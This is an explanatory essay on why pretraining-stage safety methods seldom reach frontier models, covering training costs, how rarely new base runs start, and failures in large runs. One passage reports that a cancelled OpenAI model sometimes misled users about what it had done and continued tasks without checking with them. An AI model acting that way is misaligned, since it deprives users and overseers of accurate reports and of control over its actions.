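# Why safety methods that change pretraining rarely reach frontier AI models

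## How a frontier model is built, and which safety methods must enter at the start

A large language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build their chatbots on these models, which they train in stages. The first and longest stage is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text across trillions of examples. In the shorter stages that follow, developers train the model to be an assistant that answers questions and declines dangerous requests.

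Most safety training happens in the shorter stages after pretraining. Some researchers have proposed starting earlier by changing the training text, the training goal, or the network's internal layout. Developers can adopt most of these proposals only when they begin a new pretraining run, and few are documented as being used in a frontier model (one of the most capable of its day). The main exception is filtering the training text. Anthropic also uses one pretraining idea in its Claude models, but moved it to the end of the run.

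### From raw text to a base model

Developers begin by collecting web pages, books, code and documents. Lambert (2026), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, puts the usual amount at 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more. A token is a chunk of text, often a short word or part of a longer one, and a trillion of them take up three to five terabytes. Developers gather and filter 10 to 20 times more than they use. Engineers delete duplicates, spam and broken pages, then set the proportions of the remaining sources.

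In pretraining, the model works through that mixture and guesses the next token at every position. Take the words "The president of the United States in 2006 was". The model spreads its probability over all the tokens it knows, and suppose it gives 60% to "George", which is how the text in fact goes on. Training then computes the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came: here −ln 0.6, or about 0.5. Had the model given "George" only 1%, the loss would have been about 4.6. Over a text of T tokens the loss is the average:

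L = −(1/T) × Σ ln p(token t | all tokens before t)

After each batch of text, the training algorithm slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the billions to trillions of numbers inside a modern network, in the direction that would have lowered the loss L. L does not measure honesty or harm, so a model can lower it equally well by predicting a page of bread recipes or a page on nerve agent synthesis.

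The result is the base model, which continues text and does little else. Lambert gives the sentence about 2006 to the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. It continued "George W. Bush, the governor of Florida in 2006 was Jeb Bush" and went on to name a senator, as a list of office-holders might. Tülu 3 405B, which has been through the later stages, gave the president's name and his years in office, then stopped.

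Many developers now end pretraining with a short extra stage, midtraining, which keeps the same objective but changes the text. For *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues pretrained models of 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, then midtrained them on 50 billion more tokens. The midtraining data included longer documents, better-quality text, and a billion tokens of multiple-choice questions to teach the format of later tests. They also extended the context window, the amount of text the model can take into account at once, from 2,048 to 16,384 tokens. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models with a published training recipe, describes two parallel midtraining runs of 100 billion tokens each, whose results the team merged into one model. Midtraining can start from a saved copy of a nearly finished base model, which matters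 a good deal for safety methods.

### From base model to assistant

Post-training covers all training after the base model and starts with supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect conversations that pair prompts with the responses they want, then train the model on them with the same next-token loss as before, computed only on the responses. This takes far less data than the earlier stages. Tice and colleagues used 2.15 million conversations, or about 4 billion tokens over two passes, compared with 550 billion tokens in the earlier stages.

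Reinforcement learning follows. Here the model writes responses of its own, a scoring system rates them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback the score comes from a reward model, a second network that has learned from people's choices between pairs of responses (AI systems now make many of those choices). Training maximises

J = E[r(x, y)] − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

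where r is the reward for response y to prompt x, π is the model in training and π_ref is the version it started from. The KL term measures how far the two have drifted apart, and β sets the price of drifting. So the standard recipe contains an explicit penalty for moving far from the starting model. Where a computer can check the answer, as with a sum or a piece of code that must pass its tests, developers skip the reward model and score the result directly. Lambert describes a general shift of compute towards this last kind of training.

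Lambert thinks most of a finished assistant's ability comes from pretraining, with the base model setting the ceiling and post-training drawing out what is already there. If he is right, knowledge of how to make a pathogen enters the weights early, and safety training mostly teaches the model when to withhold it. That is a large part of the case for intervening earlier. But Lambert leaves open whether reinforcement learning at today's scale also teaches new abilities. The Olmo team ran it for about 28 days on 224 chips, and performance was still improving when they had to stop. If models learn a lot at that stage, careful pretraining does less to determine what they can do.

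### What a pretraining run costs

Developers count computation in FLOP, single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers, or in H100-hours. An H100-hour is one hour's work by one Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip that rents for about $2 an hour. A rule of thumb links the size of a run to its cost. As *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026) sets it out in an appendix, training takes about 6N FLOP per token for a model with N parameters. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, then turn FLOP into money:

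cost = FLOP ÷ (peak chip speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

The 6.9-billion-parameter models of Tice and colleagues are a convenient test. Training one on 550 billion tokens takes about 6 × 6.9 billion × 550 billion, or 2.3 × 10²², FLOP. One H100 running at its peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second would need about 6,400 hours. Tice and colleagues report about 20,000 hours per run, so their chips ran at roughly a third of peak speed, within the 15% to 35% that Denain and Wu assume for pretraining. At $2 an hour, a run costs about $40,000.

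An academic group can afford that, and much research on pretraining and safety happens at this scale. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), another attempt to shape a model's behaviour from the first token, needed 40 hours on 160 chips for a 3-billion-parameter model.

Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks AI development, estimates that xAI used 246 million H100-hours to train its flagship model Grok 4, released in July 2025, at a cost of $490 million. That is about 12,000 times the compute used in one run by Tice and colleagues. It equals roughly 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the largest known training run in Epoch AI's undated summary of its findings. The estimate is uncertain because it relies on what xAI had disclosed about the previous model, Grok 3, and on an assumption about how far the company scaled up from there. It covers all of training, with no separate figure for pretraining.

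For GPT-4.5, which OpenAI trained in 2024, Epoch AI estimates a cluster of 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per GPU-hour. Multiplying the low figures together, and then the high ones, gives a cost of about $130 million to $1.2 billion, so outside estimates are very uncertain. At least one flagship model cost less: Anthropic told the writer Ethan Mollick, in a correction that the blogger Simon Willison reproduced, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars.

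Less is known about the 2026 models. Epoch AI's table of models leaves training compute blank for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and no developer of a closed 2026 flagship is known to have published a figure. For GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) gives an estimate of 100,000 chips, 90 to 120 days, and $500 million to $1 billion. The article doesn't name the source of the estimate, and the dollar range is what that many chips would cost to rent for that long at $2.50 to $3.50 an hour each. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities* also gives the figure of 100,000 and identifies the chips as Blackwells, a later generation than the H100, so Astra's chip-hours are not directly comparable with Grok 4's. It seems safe to say that the largest runs cost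 hundreds of millions of dollars, but a more precise figure would be a guess. The trend is clearer. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the cost of training frontier models has been growing about 3.5-fold a year.

Pretraining takes most of the compute wherever developers publish the split. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes a smaller model that used about 235,000 of its 250,000 chip-hours for pretraining and about 4,000 for post-training. Olmo 3's main pretraining phase ran for 9.5 days on 512 chips and then 35 days on 1,024, close to a million chip-hours. The long reinforcement learning run that Lambert describes, on the follow-up model Olmo 3.1, would add about 150,000. Closed developers may now use a much larger share of their compute for reinforcement learning, but they do not publish the figure. For OpenAI's first reasoning models, Epoch AI could only assume that the extra training took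 between 1% and 30% of the base model's compute.

The final run also uses a small part of a developer's research and development compute. Denain and Wu put the share at 9.6% for OpenAI in 2024, 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai. The last two are Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they went public. The rest goes to experiments at various scales, synthetic data, and models that are never released. A new pretraining method has to get into those experiments before anyone considers it for the final run.

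Besides cost, the stages differ in how many attempts a developer gets. The Olmo 3 team repeated each part of post-training several times with different settings. For supervised fine-tuning, they tried four learning rates at once and had all four results in 36 hours. They did pretraining only once, and it took 47 days. A developer can redo disappointing fine-tuning the same week, but if the base model is disappointing, they have to accept it, try to fix it in later stages, or pay to train another. Companies often build several releases on one base model.

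### Three ways to change pretraining for safety

Safety methods that act on pretraining fall into three families, according to whether they alter the data, the objective or the architecture.

Some safety methods change the pretraining data. Developers can remove text, such as papers on enhancing viruses, or add it, such as machine-written documents in which AI systems behave well. They hope that removing text will keep the model from learning dangerous knowledge, and that adding it will give the model better expectations about how an AI behaves. Later fine-tuning would then have less to suppress, and an attacker would have less to recover. Most of these methods do not change the training software.

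Changing the training objective changes what the model learns to do with the text. In the best-known example, conditional training, each passage carries a tag that marks whether it meets some preference, such as containing no insults. The model still learns from the bad passages, but it learns to recognize them as bad, and developers can later ask for only the good kind. The hope is that the model acquires the preference as it learns language, whereas post-training has to add one after habits have already formed.

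A network's architecture is its fixed plan, including how many layers it has, which parts feed into which, and how many parts are active at a time. Some researchers want architectures whose inner workings people can understand. Others want to confine dangerous knowledge to one part of the weights that a developer can cut out, which is known as knowledge localisation. Some versions of knowledge localisation leave the architecture alone and control which weights each document may change during training, so this family of methods overlaps with the others. Both approaches can provide structure that post-training cannot readily add, because fine-tuning adjusts the values of the weights within an existing architecture.

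All three families rely on the idea that what a model learns early is hard to remove. Tice and colleagues point to earlier work on "alignment elasticity", in which models given further training moved back towards tendencies from pretraining. In their own experiment, the differences in behaviour caused by pretraining data shrank but persisted after every model had gone through identical post-training. That result is encouraging, but it comes from small models tested on multiple-choice scenarios. Nobody outside the developers can check how far it applies to a flagship model that has been through months of reinforcement learning.

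Durability also matters more for open-weight models than for closed ones. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can fine-tune away its refusals, so keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model during pretraining is a real defence. The developer of a closed model controls what fine-tuning outsiders can do, and can monitor the model and retrain it when a problem appears. Getting pretraining right therefore has less benefit for closed models, or is at least easier to put off, and most flagship models are closed.

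Methods in all three families have published results, mostly on models thousands of times cheaper than a flagship. Basic filtering of pretraining data is common among large developers. Preference tags and safety-motivated architectures have no well-documented use in any current flagship, and the one idea known to have reached Claude was added in midtraining. The narrow question here is why developers adopted basic filtering but mostly not the other methods.

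Companies that will not publish how much compute they used are unlikely to describe every tag and filter in their training data, so a safety method could be in use today without any public mention. Outsiders therefore have trouble telling whether a method is unused or just undisclosed, and the evidence for distinguishing the two varies a lot from one method to the next.

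## How often a new pretraining run begins

A method that changes pretraining can reach a flagship model only when a developer trains a new base model, which happens much less often than a product release. OpenAI released GPT-5, 5.1, 5.2, 5.3-Codex, 5.4 and 5.5 between August 2025 and April 2026, about one every seven weeks. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5, its first fully retrained base model since GPT-4.5*, only the last of these had a fully retrained base. If that is right, OpenAI could have added a new post-training method to any of the first five releases, but not a new pretraining method.

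### Why a run closes to changes

A network's parameters are useful only in the layout in which they were trained, so a developer who wants different layers, or a separate compartment for dangerous knowledge, generally has to start again from random parameters. Engineers can change the training data at any point in a run, but the model keeps what it has learned from the earlier text. If they add a filter halfway through a run of 10 trillion tokens, the model has already trained on 5 trillion unfiltered tokens.

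Developers do interrupt runs. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz that the company often stops a run, analyses it and restarts it, as it did with GPT-4, GPT-4.5 and its reasoning models (Kantrowitz 2025, *OpenAI Chief Research Officer Mark Chen*). He described these stops as a chance to diagnose the model and intervene if necessary. Developers could add a safety change when they restart a run, although a team in the middle of a repair has little reason to add another untested change.

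The practical deadline for adding a safety method falls before the run starts. Engineers first have to collect and filter the text, settle the data mixture and fit the network to the chips, and a late change to any of these can delay the run. No developer is known to publish the date when its plans become final.

Pretraining is expensive, so developers have good reason to use the resulting model more than once. For example, OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but cancelled the launch after internal tests. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model sometimes misled users about what it had done and sometimes carried on with a task without checking with them. Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted* reports that OpenAI still hopes to build future GPT-6 models on the same base. 24 Chasa's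 *OpenAI отмени пускането на новия си модел GPT-6.1 Astra*, a Bulgarian report that also draws on the Journal, describes this as a plan rather than a hope.

That may well be the right engineering decision, since OpenAI is not known to have traced the fault to pretraining. But a safety failure serious enough to cancel a flagship model did not, by itself, give OpenAI an opportunity to add a safety method to pretraining. GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November, about seven weeks after the cancellation. That is too short for a flagship pretraining run plus post-training, so its base model was almost certainly finished or already in training when OpenAI cancelled its predecessor.

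### The record from 2024 to 2026

Companies rarely announce a new base model, so outsiders have to infer the timing of pretraining runs from scattered statements. The record is fullest for OpenAI, which released GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-4o in May 2024. The blogger thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between those two releases. A model's vocabulary is built into the network, so a new tokenizer almost certainly meant a new pretraining run. GPT-4.5 followed in February 2025 and GPT-5.5 in April 2026.

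Those releases are roughly 14, 9 and 14 months apart, a little over 12 months on average. The list includes only runs that led to a known flagship, so it may undercount pretraining runs by leaving out any that OpenAI abandoned or kept to itself.

GPT-5 is missing from the list, and Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) offers an explanation. According to Epoch AI, developers until recently spent about 100 times as much compute on pretraining as on post-training for most models. Around September 2024, researchers found better ways to train models to reason through problems, and tripling post-training compute became at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute. By Epoch AI's rough estimate, a developer could now use a tenth of the pretraining compute and get the same performance. In its illustration, $20 million of pretraining followed by $2 million of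 post-training with the new methods matches $200 million of pretraining followed by $2 million of post-training with the old ones.

This explains how GPT-5 could be cheaper and still better at many tasks, but not why OpenAI didn't apply the new techniques to GPT-4.5 or a larger model. Epoch AI attributes that mostly to time. Reinforcement learning on a bigger model needs more chips and more experiments, and OpenAI lacked the post-training data to scale much further. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were consistently ahead at coding. A new pretraining run would have taken months, with post-training still to do afterwards, so OpenAI scaled post-training on a smaller model as far as it could and released it in August.

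Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer he believes OpenAI judged GPT-4.5 to be worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model, and saw this as "a big disaster". Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that if compute had grown a hundredfold, as in earlier generations, GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP of pretraining, twice the estimated total for Grok 4.

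All of this is inference from outside OpenAI. Epoch AI also considers a rival explanation, that OpenAI wanted a small model because it would be cheaper to run for customers. It gives this less weight because OpenAI could have trained a small model to imitate a large one. Under either explanation, OpenAI got better returns from post-training than from a bigger base model for more than a year, and had less reason to start training one.

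OpenAI has since published numbers that allow a partial check. In November 2026 its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released the log-perplexity of its base models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra, and of an unreleased internal model. Log-perplexity is the average loss L described earlier, so lower is better. OpenAI measured it on code held out of training, according to Raschka (2026), *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. Microsoft used the same test and reported 0.819 for its MAI-2 base model, which it placed close to the base of GPT-5.6 Sol. A loss of 0.819 means that the geometric average of the probabilities the model gave to the correct next token was about 44%.

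On thezvi's reading, the base models of GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 score about the same on a test made of code, although they are almost three years apart. GPT-4.5 did better, scoring roughly level with GPT-5.5. That fits Epoch AI's claim that OpenAI built GPT-5 on a smaller model than GPT-4.5. Scores improve from GPT-5.3 onwards, which is harder to reconcile with The Next Web's claim that the first fully retrained base came two versions later. OpenAI may have trained an existing base for longer or given it more code in midtraining. Either would lower the loss on this test without a new pretraining run.

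The measurement could also be misleading. GPT-4's score is hard to compare with later ones because the tokenizer changed, and OpenAI concedes that the held-out sample is small. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact, though thezvi doubts this.

### Which 2026 models had new base models

GPT-5.5 has the strongest evidence of a new pretraining run. Besides The Next Web's description, there is a SiliconANGLE (2026) report from 27 March that OpenAI had just finished pretraining a model known internally as Spud. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, and Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* (2026) confirms that this was Spud. Four weeks is very short for post-training and safety testing, so pretraining may have ended earlier than the report implied.

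GPT-6 Astra, released in September, probably had a new base model too. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, credits "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment". Astra was the first model to train on more than 100,000 GPUs at the Stargate data centre in Texas, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила GPT-6 Astra* (2026). This evidence is inconclusive, since reinforcement learning also uses GPUs and a bet on pretraining could mean extending an older model. But thezvi sees a "huge leap" in log-perplexity between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2, and the simplest explanation is a new base model somewhere in the GPT-6 line.

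The evidence for Anthropic is thinner. In its system card, the safety document that accompanies a release, Anthropic described Claude Mythos Preview as a "striking leap" over Claude Opus 4.6 on many benchmarks. In *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card*, a forum reader thought "a new big base model" explained why Mythos made fewer factual errors and did so much better on tests of memory. This is only a guess, though a sensible one, because larger base models usually retain more facts.

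Knowledge cutoffs are weak evidence of a new pretraining run. A cutoff is the date at which a model's training text ends, and two models with the same cutoff may well share a base. According to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 has a cutoff of June 2026 and came out on 9 November. Anthropic could have pretrained a new base and finished the model within about five months, or it could have refreshed an older base with recent documents. Anthropic did reuse the underlying model for Claude Mythos 5.2, which it released the same day with fewer safeguards on cybersecurity and biology.

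Google's pretraining schedule is the hardest to determine. Google released Gemini 4 Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon within nine days in November, following Gemini 4 Argon. The four models could come from separate pretraining runs or be several products from one family, and no known public statement settles which.

### How long a finished method waits

To illustrate how this affects a research team, suppose that a developer starts a flagship run every 12 months, freezes its plans 3 months before the start, and releases the model 6 months after the start. The 12-month interval matches OpenAI's average up to GPT-5.5. The 6 months to release are reasonable if pretraining takes the 90 to 165 days that Epoch AI estimated for GPT-4.5 and post-training adds a month or more. The 3-month freeze is an assumption.

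A team is equally likely to finish its method at any point in the cycle, so the next freeze is on average 6 months away. Then come 3 months until the run starts and 6 until the release:

average wait = 12/2 + 3 + 6 = 15 months

A team that finishes the day before a freeze waits 9 months, while one that finishes the day after waits 21. A post-training change that needs a month of training and tests before going into a monthly update takes 1.5 months on average, including half a month of waiting for the next slot. If updates come every seven weeks, as OpenAI's numbered releases did, the average is still under two months.

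The difference grows when a method needs revising, as new methods usually do. The pretraining team sees its method in a released flagship at month 15. The next freeze is 3 months later, and if the team needs longer than that to understand the result, it has to wait another year. If it makes the freeze, it gets a second result at month 27, by which time the post-training team could have had about 26.

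Researchers inside a company can still run smaller experiments during those 15 months. But they can't quickly run a full-size test followed by the full course of post-training, and that result is the most likely to persuade a sceptical colleague.

The field can also change during a long wait between pretraining runs. This happened with GPT-4.5, although OpenAI built that model to improve capability, not safety. Chen explained that the gap after GPT-4 was longer partly because OpenAI had been concentrating on reasoning, and by the time the large model appeared, reasoning methods had changed how useful a large base model was. Safety methods face the same problem. Researchers might tune a set of preference tags on models that answer questions in a chat window, then see the tags used to train a flagship model that spends hours operating a computer. The tags might still help, but the evidence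 for them would come from a different kind of system.

### Whether the wait has become shorter

The best objection to this picture is that new pretraining runs may have become more frequent in 2026. If GPT-6.2 Astra had a new base, only a little over four months passed between GPT-5.5 and its successor, compared with an average of more than 12 before that. OpenAI also has an internal model that already scores better than Astra. Epoch AI predicted something like this in 2025, reasoning that post-training would soon take up so much of the budget that developers could no longer scale it cheaply and would go back to larger training runs overall. Raschka expects the big companies to keep investing in pretraining, with some of the gains coming from dull work such as deciding how much code to include in the training data.

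More frequent runs shorten the wait less than one might expect. In the table, only the time between starts varies, while the 3-month freeze and the 6 months to release stay the same.

| Months between starts | Average wait (months) | Shortest to longest wait (months) | Months before a later flagship can use the lessons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 15 | 9 to 21 | 12 |
| 6 | 12 | 9 to 15 | 12 |
| 4 | 11 | 9 to 13 | 12 |

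Starting runs three times as often saves only 4 months on average, because the freeze and the training still take 9 months. The last column is the same for all three schedules. A model released 6 months after its run began can inform only plans that freeze after its release, and the first run with such plans starts at month 12 in each case. With four months between starts, another run begins, and the plans for the one after it freeze, before anyone has seen how the method did in a finished product. Developers can learn sooner by testing a base model before release, but they can't test how it behaves after post-training until post-training is done.

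Even 9 months may be too pessimistic. If Fable 5.2 did have a new base, it was released about five months after its training data ended. If runs start every four months and take five months to reach release, the average wait would be 2 + 5 = 7 months, less than half the original figure. But developers can change the data after they have fixed the architecture and training objective, so 7 months is closer to a best case for filtering than an estimate for all pretraining methods. The evidence for faster runs also comes mostly from one company and one interval between releases.

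Developers rarely disclose when a pretraining run will begin, but Anthropic has announced a delay to one. On 30 November 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that pretraining of the next frontier model would start in January instead of November. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Amodei wanted time to improve the security of the model's weights and "the quality of its alignment". Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical staff from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference to projects that include alignment.

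Anthropic could use the extra weeks to add a safety change to the run if it is willing to reopen its plans. Under the assumptions above, those plans froze in August for a November start, or in October if the delay also moved the deadline. A method finished in December would miss both dates. If the following run starts in January 2028 and its model is released six months later, users would first see the method in July 2028, 19 months after it was ready, unless Anthropic could add it to an existing base model in midtraining.

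## What an untested change can do to a flagship run

A developer could avoid much of this waiting by using a new safety method in its next flagship run without first testing it at full size. Developers are reluctant to do that, partly because large runs often go wrong even without new methods.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on the family that includes Llama 3.1 405B, describes a 54-day stretch of pretraining on about 16,000 chips that had 419 unexpected interruptions, or roughly one every three hours. Confirmed or suspected hardware faults accounted for about 78% of them. The chips work in step, so one failure can stop the whole job. But software handled nearly all the restarts, and engineers had to make a significant manual intervention only three times.

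Crashes like these erase only the work done since the last checkpoint, a copy of the model that engineers save regularly. A flaw in the training recipe is worse, because it comes back after every restart. If it doesn't crash the run, the engineers may not find it for weeks.

### Faults that small tests miss

Some recipes work in a small model and fail in a large one. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) describes how Meta trained a 175-billion-parameter model to match OpenAI's GPT-3. Meta kept most of GPT-3's settings to reduce the risk of instability, but the loss still diverged more than once, meaning it climbed and did not come back down. The engineers returned to an earlier checkpoint, lowered the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) and carried on. They also tried a simpler optimiser (the algorithm that works out the adjustments), but progress soon stalled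 and they switched back.

The team kept a 114-page public logbook of the run. *OPT-175B*, a page of notes on the project, dates the run from 5 November 2021 to 6 January 2022 and estimates that the job was running for only 52% to 59% of that time. Hardware failures added to the problems with the recipe and contributed to at least 35 manual restarts.

Zhang and colleagues also left out parts of the Pile, a public collection of text, because in a test model with 1.3 billion parameters those parts tended to cause sudden jumps in the size of the adjustments made during training. Changing the data alone can therefore destabilize training, and a test on a small model will sometimes reveal the problem.

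Other faults appear only when the model is large. *Production Pre-Training at Scale* (Foreman, Nichols and colleagues, 2026), a talk about training language models at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, compares several optimisers on a model with 2 billion parameters. Only SophiaG, a newer optimiser, kept the loss low and the adjustments under control. At 80 billion parameters SophiaG diverged, and so did Muon, another new optimiser. The team suspects that some values became too large for the 16-bit number format, but has not determined whether the format or the algorithms caused the failures.

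In their safety research, Tice and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters, far smaller than the models on which SophiaG broke down. A developer can't infer from a smooth run at that scale that a method is safe to use in a flagship run.

Researchers can sometimes reproduce a large model's problem in a small one. *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities* (2023) covers two failures that engineers had described in large models. In one, the scores that decide how much each token draws on the others grow until training fails. A high learning rate caused both failures in small models, and the remedies engineers use at scale worked there too. A safety team without a large cluster could stress-test its method the same way, but it would find only the failures that a high learning rate brings out. Those probably don't include a number that overflows because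 a matrix is very wide.

### Faults that leave the loss looking normal

Engineers notice when the loss diverges, but a run can also fail without that warning. Foreman and colleagues describe a model that trained for more than 17,000 steps with a reasonable-looking loss curve but learned hardly anything useful. Its score on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, stayed at about 27%, which is what guessing would give.

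The cause was rounding. The team stored the parameters in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that saves memory. Near 1, bfloat16 numbers are about 0.0078 apart. The model's normalisation layers, which keep the signals inside the network at a steady size, start with parameters of exactly 1, and each training step should have changed them by about 0.000016. That is hundreds of times too small to register, so every change was rounded away and the parameters stayed at 1. Parameters in other layers start much closer to zero, where the gaps are smaller, so those layers could learn and bring the loss down.

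The team then switched to 32-bit storage. A 20-billion-parameter model's score on ARC-Easy rose from 27% to 44% within 800 steps, whereas under the old setup it had stayed flat for 2,500. The new run also used twice as many machines, so the storage change may not explain all of the improvement, but parameters that had not moved in 17,000 steps are strong evidence that the old storage format was a problem.

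This fault came from combining bfloat16 storage with normalisation parameters that start at 1. Bfloat16 works for parameters that start small, and normalisation parameters that start at 1 work in 32 bits. *Notes on pretraining parallelisms*, a blog post that reports a conversation with an unnamed specialist, explains why combinations worry pretraining teams. Random errors tend to cancel out over a long run, but a bias pushes the same way at every step. If engineers combine a dozen improvements that each have a slight bias, the total can be serious even though every improvement passed its own test. Twenty changes make 190 possible pairs, and no developer can afford a large trial run for each.

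The post gives an example from the original GPT-4, which is hearsay but technically plausible. OpenAI's chips were apparently adding up corrections in a 16-bit format that cannot represent every whole number above 2,048. When a running total reaches 2,048 and the next item is 1, the sum rounds back to 2,048. Adding 1 ten thousand times therefore gives 2,048, about a fifth of the correct total. According to the post, this made GPT-4's training slow at first.

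The measurement can also be wrong. After an update to the Argonne team's training software, the reported loss was a twelfth of its true value, although the model was training correctly. The team caught the error because it knew what the starting loss should be. An untrained model spreads its guesses roughly evenly over its vocabulary, here 256,128 tokens, so its loss should start near ln(256,128), or about 12.45, but the log showed 1.07.

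A safety method could easily introduce a fault that nobody notices in the loss. Suppose preference tags slightly weakened a model's understanding of long documents. The loss would barely change because it is an average over trillions of tokens. Engineers might discover the weakness only when post-training for long tasks went badly, after nearly all the pretraining compute had been used.

### How OpenAI handled the GPT-4.5 run

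The fullest public account of how a leading developer handles these risks is a conversation that OpenAI released in April 2025 with three people who worked on GPT-4.5, including Amin Tootoonchian, its chief system architect. Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, a set of machine-written notes with transcript excerpts, gives the timeline. OpenAI began the project about two years before the conversation, when it knew that a large new cluster was coming. The team was preparing about a year before training started, and did several very large de-risking runs, which are trial runs that test whether planned changes are safe to include. In the last six to nine months before launch, researchers and systems engineers designed the model and the infrastructure together. The project took hundreds of people and, by the team's account, almost all of OpenAI's effort.

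OpenAI still started the run with unresolved problems, as it almost always does. The team had to weigh fixing each known issue against delaying the start too long. GPT-4.5 needed more chips than any one cluster could supply, so OpenAI had to spread the run over several clusters, which its GPT-4 software could not do. New chips also fail more often early in their life. One team member recalled that the projected finish moved from something like two years away to a realistic date as engineers solved problems during the run.

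One hard-to-find bug crashed the run about once every hundred or thousand steps, rarely enough that a less persistent team might have ignored it. The engineers were also chasing several other bugs with different symptoms. When they voted on the likely cause, the true one got the fewest votes. It was an error in the summation function of PyTorch, an open-source software library. OpenAI used its own fast code for most calculations and fell back on PyTorch in unusual cases, and the error was in one of those rarely used paths. When an engineer corrected it, the other bugs disappeared as well. Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5* describes the bug as a source of silent correctness failures, meaning that calculations could come out wrong without any error message.

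This bug was in ordinary software, not in anything experimental OpenAI was trying, and it got past a year of preparation. Each new method gives engineers another possible cause to investigate when a run fails, even if the risk it adds is small compared with the bugs the run will have anyway. If a flagship run had included preference tags and then begun to crash every few hundred steps, someone would have had to rule out the tags.

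In an interview, the GPT-4.5 team said that when something looked really bad, it turned out to be fine about half the time. One member added that if the figure were lower, they would not be watching closely enough. So even a harmless safety method could take up days of engineers' time if its tags or masks produced an odd-looking curve that they had to explain.

The account also has evidence against extreme caution. OpenAI changed things during the run, and some of the changes helped more than the team had expected. The team was also surprised by how differently parts of its work scaled up. Small tests can therefore understate a method's value as well as overstate it, and a method that looks only mildly useful in a small model might do better in a flagship.

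*Meta Superintelligence* (Patel, Ontiveros and Zhou, 2025), an article by analysts at the research firm SemiAnalysis, also reports a problem with the test data. It says OpenAI realised mid-run that some of the private code on which it tests its models was copied from public sources, so an apparent gain in the model's ability to generalise was partly memorisation. The article gives no source for this. The GPT-4.5 team called the internal code its best held-out test, but the story could still be true, because OpenAI could have removed the copied parts.

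### Why Meta played safe with Llama 3 and took risks with Behemoth

For Llama 3, Meta chose a dense design, in which every parameter helps process every token. The main alternative was a mixture-of-experts design, which divides some layers into many sub-networks, or experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. Such a model can have far more parameters for the same amount of computation. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, Meta's engineers stayed with the dense design "to maximize training stability". It seems to have worked, since they saw few sudden jumps in the loss and never had to intervene to correct a divergence.

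They were more willing to change the data. During the run they raised the share of non-English and mathematical text, added newer web pages and cut back on sources they had found to be poor. This may be part of the reason data filtering has spread and safety-motivated architectures have not.

Meta took many more risks with Behemoth, the largest model in the Llama 4 family. *Meta reportedly delayed its Behemoth AI model rollout* (Nusca, 2025) cites a May 2025 Wall Street Journal report that engineers had struggled to improve the model's capabilities substantially. The release had slipped to June and then to "fall or later", although Meta had never publicly committed to a date. The technical explanation comes from an article of reporting and analysis by Patel and colleagues, who present it as what they believe. Meta is not known to have confirmed it.

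Part of their explanation concerns attention, the mechanism by which a model relates each token to earlier ones. The computation it needs grows with the square of the text's length. Meta used chunked attention, which cuts the text into blocks and, in most layers, lets each token draw only on its own block. Full attention over 8,000 tokens has to consider about 32 million pairs, while eight blocks of 1,000 tokens have about 4 million in total. But in those layers the first token of each block has no access to anything before it, and a model working through a long problem may need a step from an earlier block. Some layers still covered the whole text, but Patel and colleagues think they were not enough. They also believe Meta lacked the tests that would have revealed the weakness.

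Meta also used expert choice, an unusual method of sending tokens to experts. Suppose 1,000 tokens reach a layer with ten experts, and each token should go to two of them. In the usual method, token choice, a router picks the two best experts for each token. One expert may receive 600 tokens and another 20, which leaves some chips overloaded and others idle. Expert choice gives every expert its 200 highest-scoring tokens. This evens out the work, but some tokens go to many experts and others to none.

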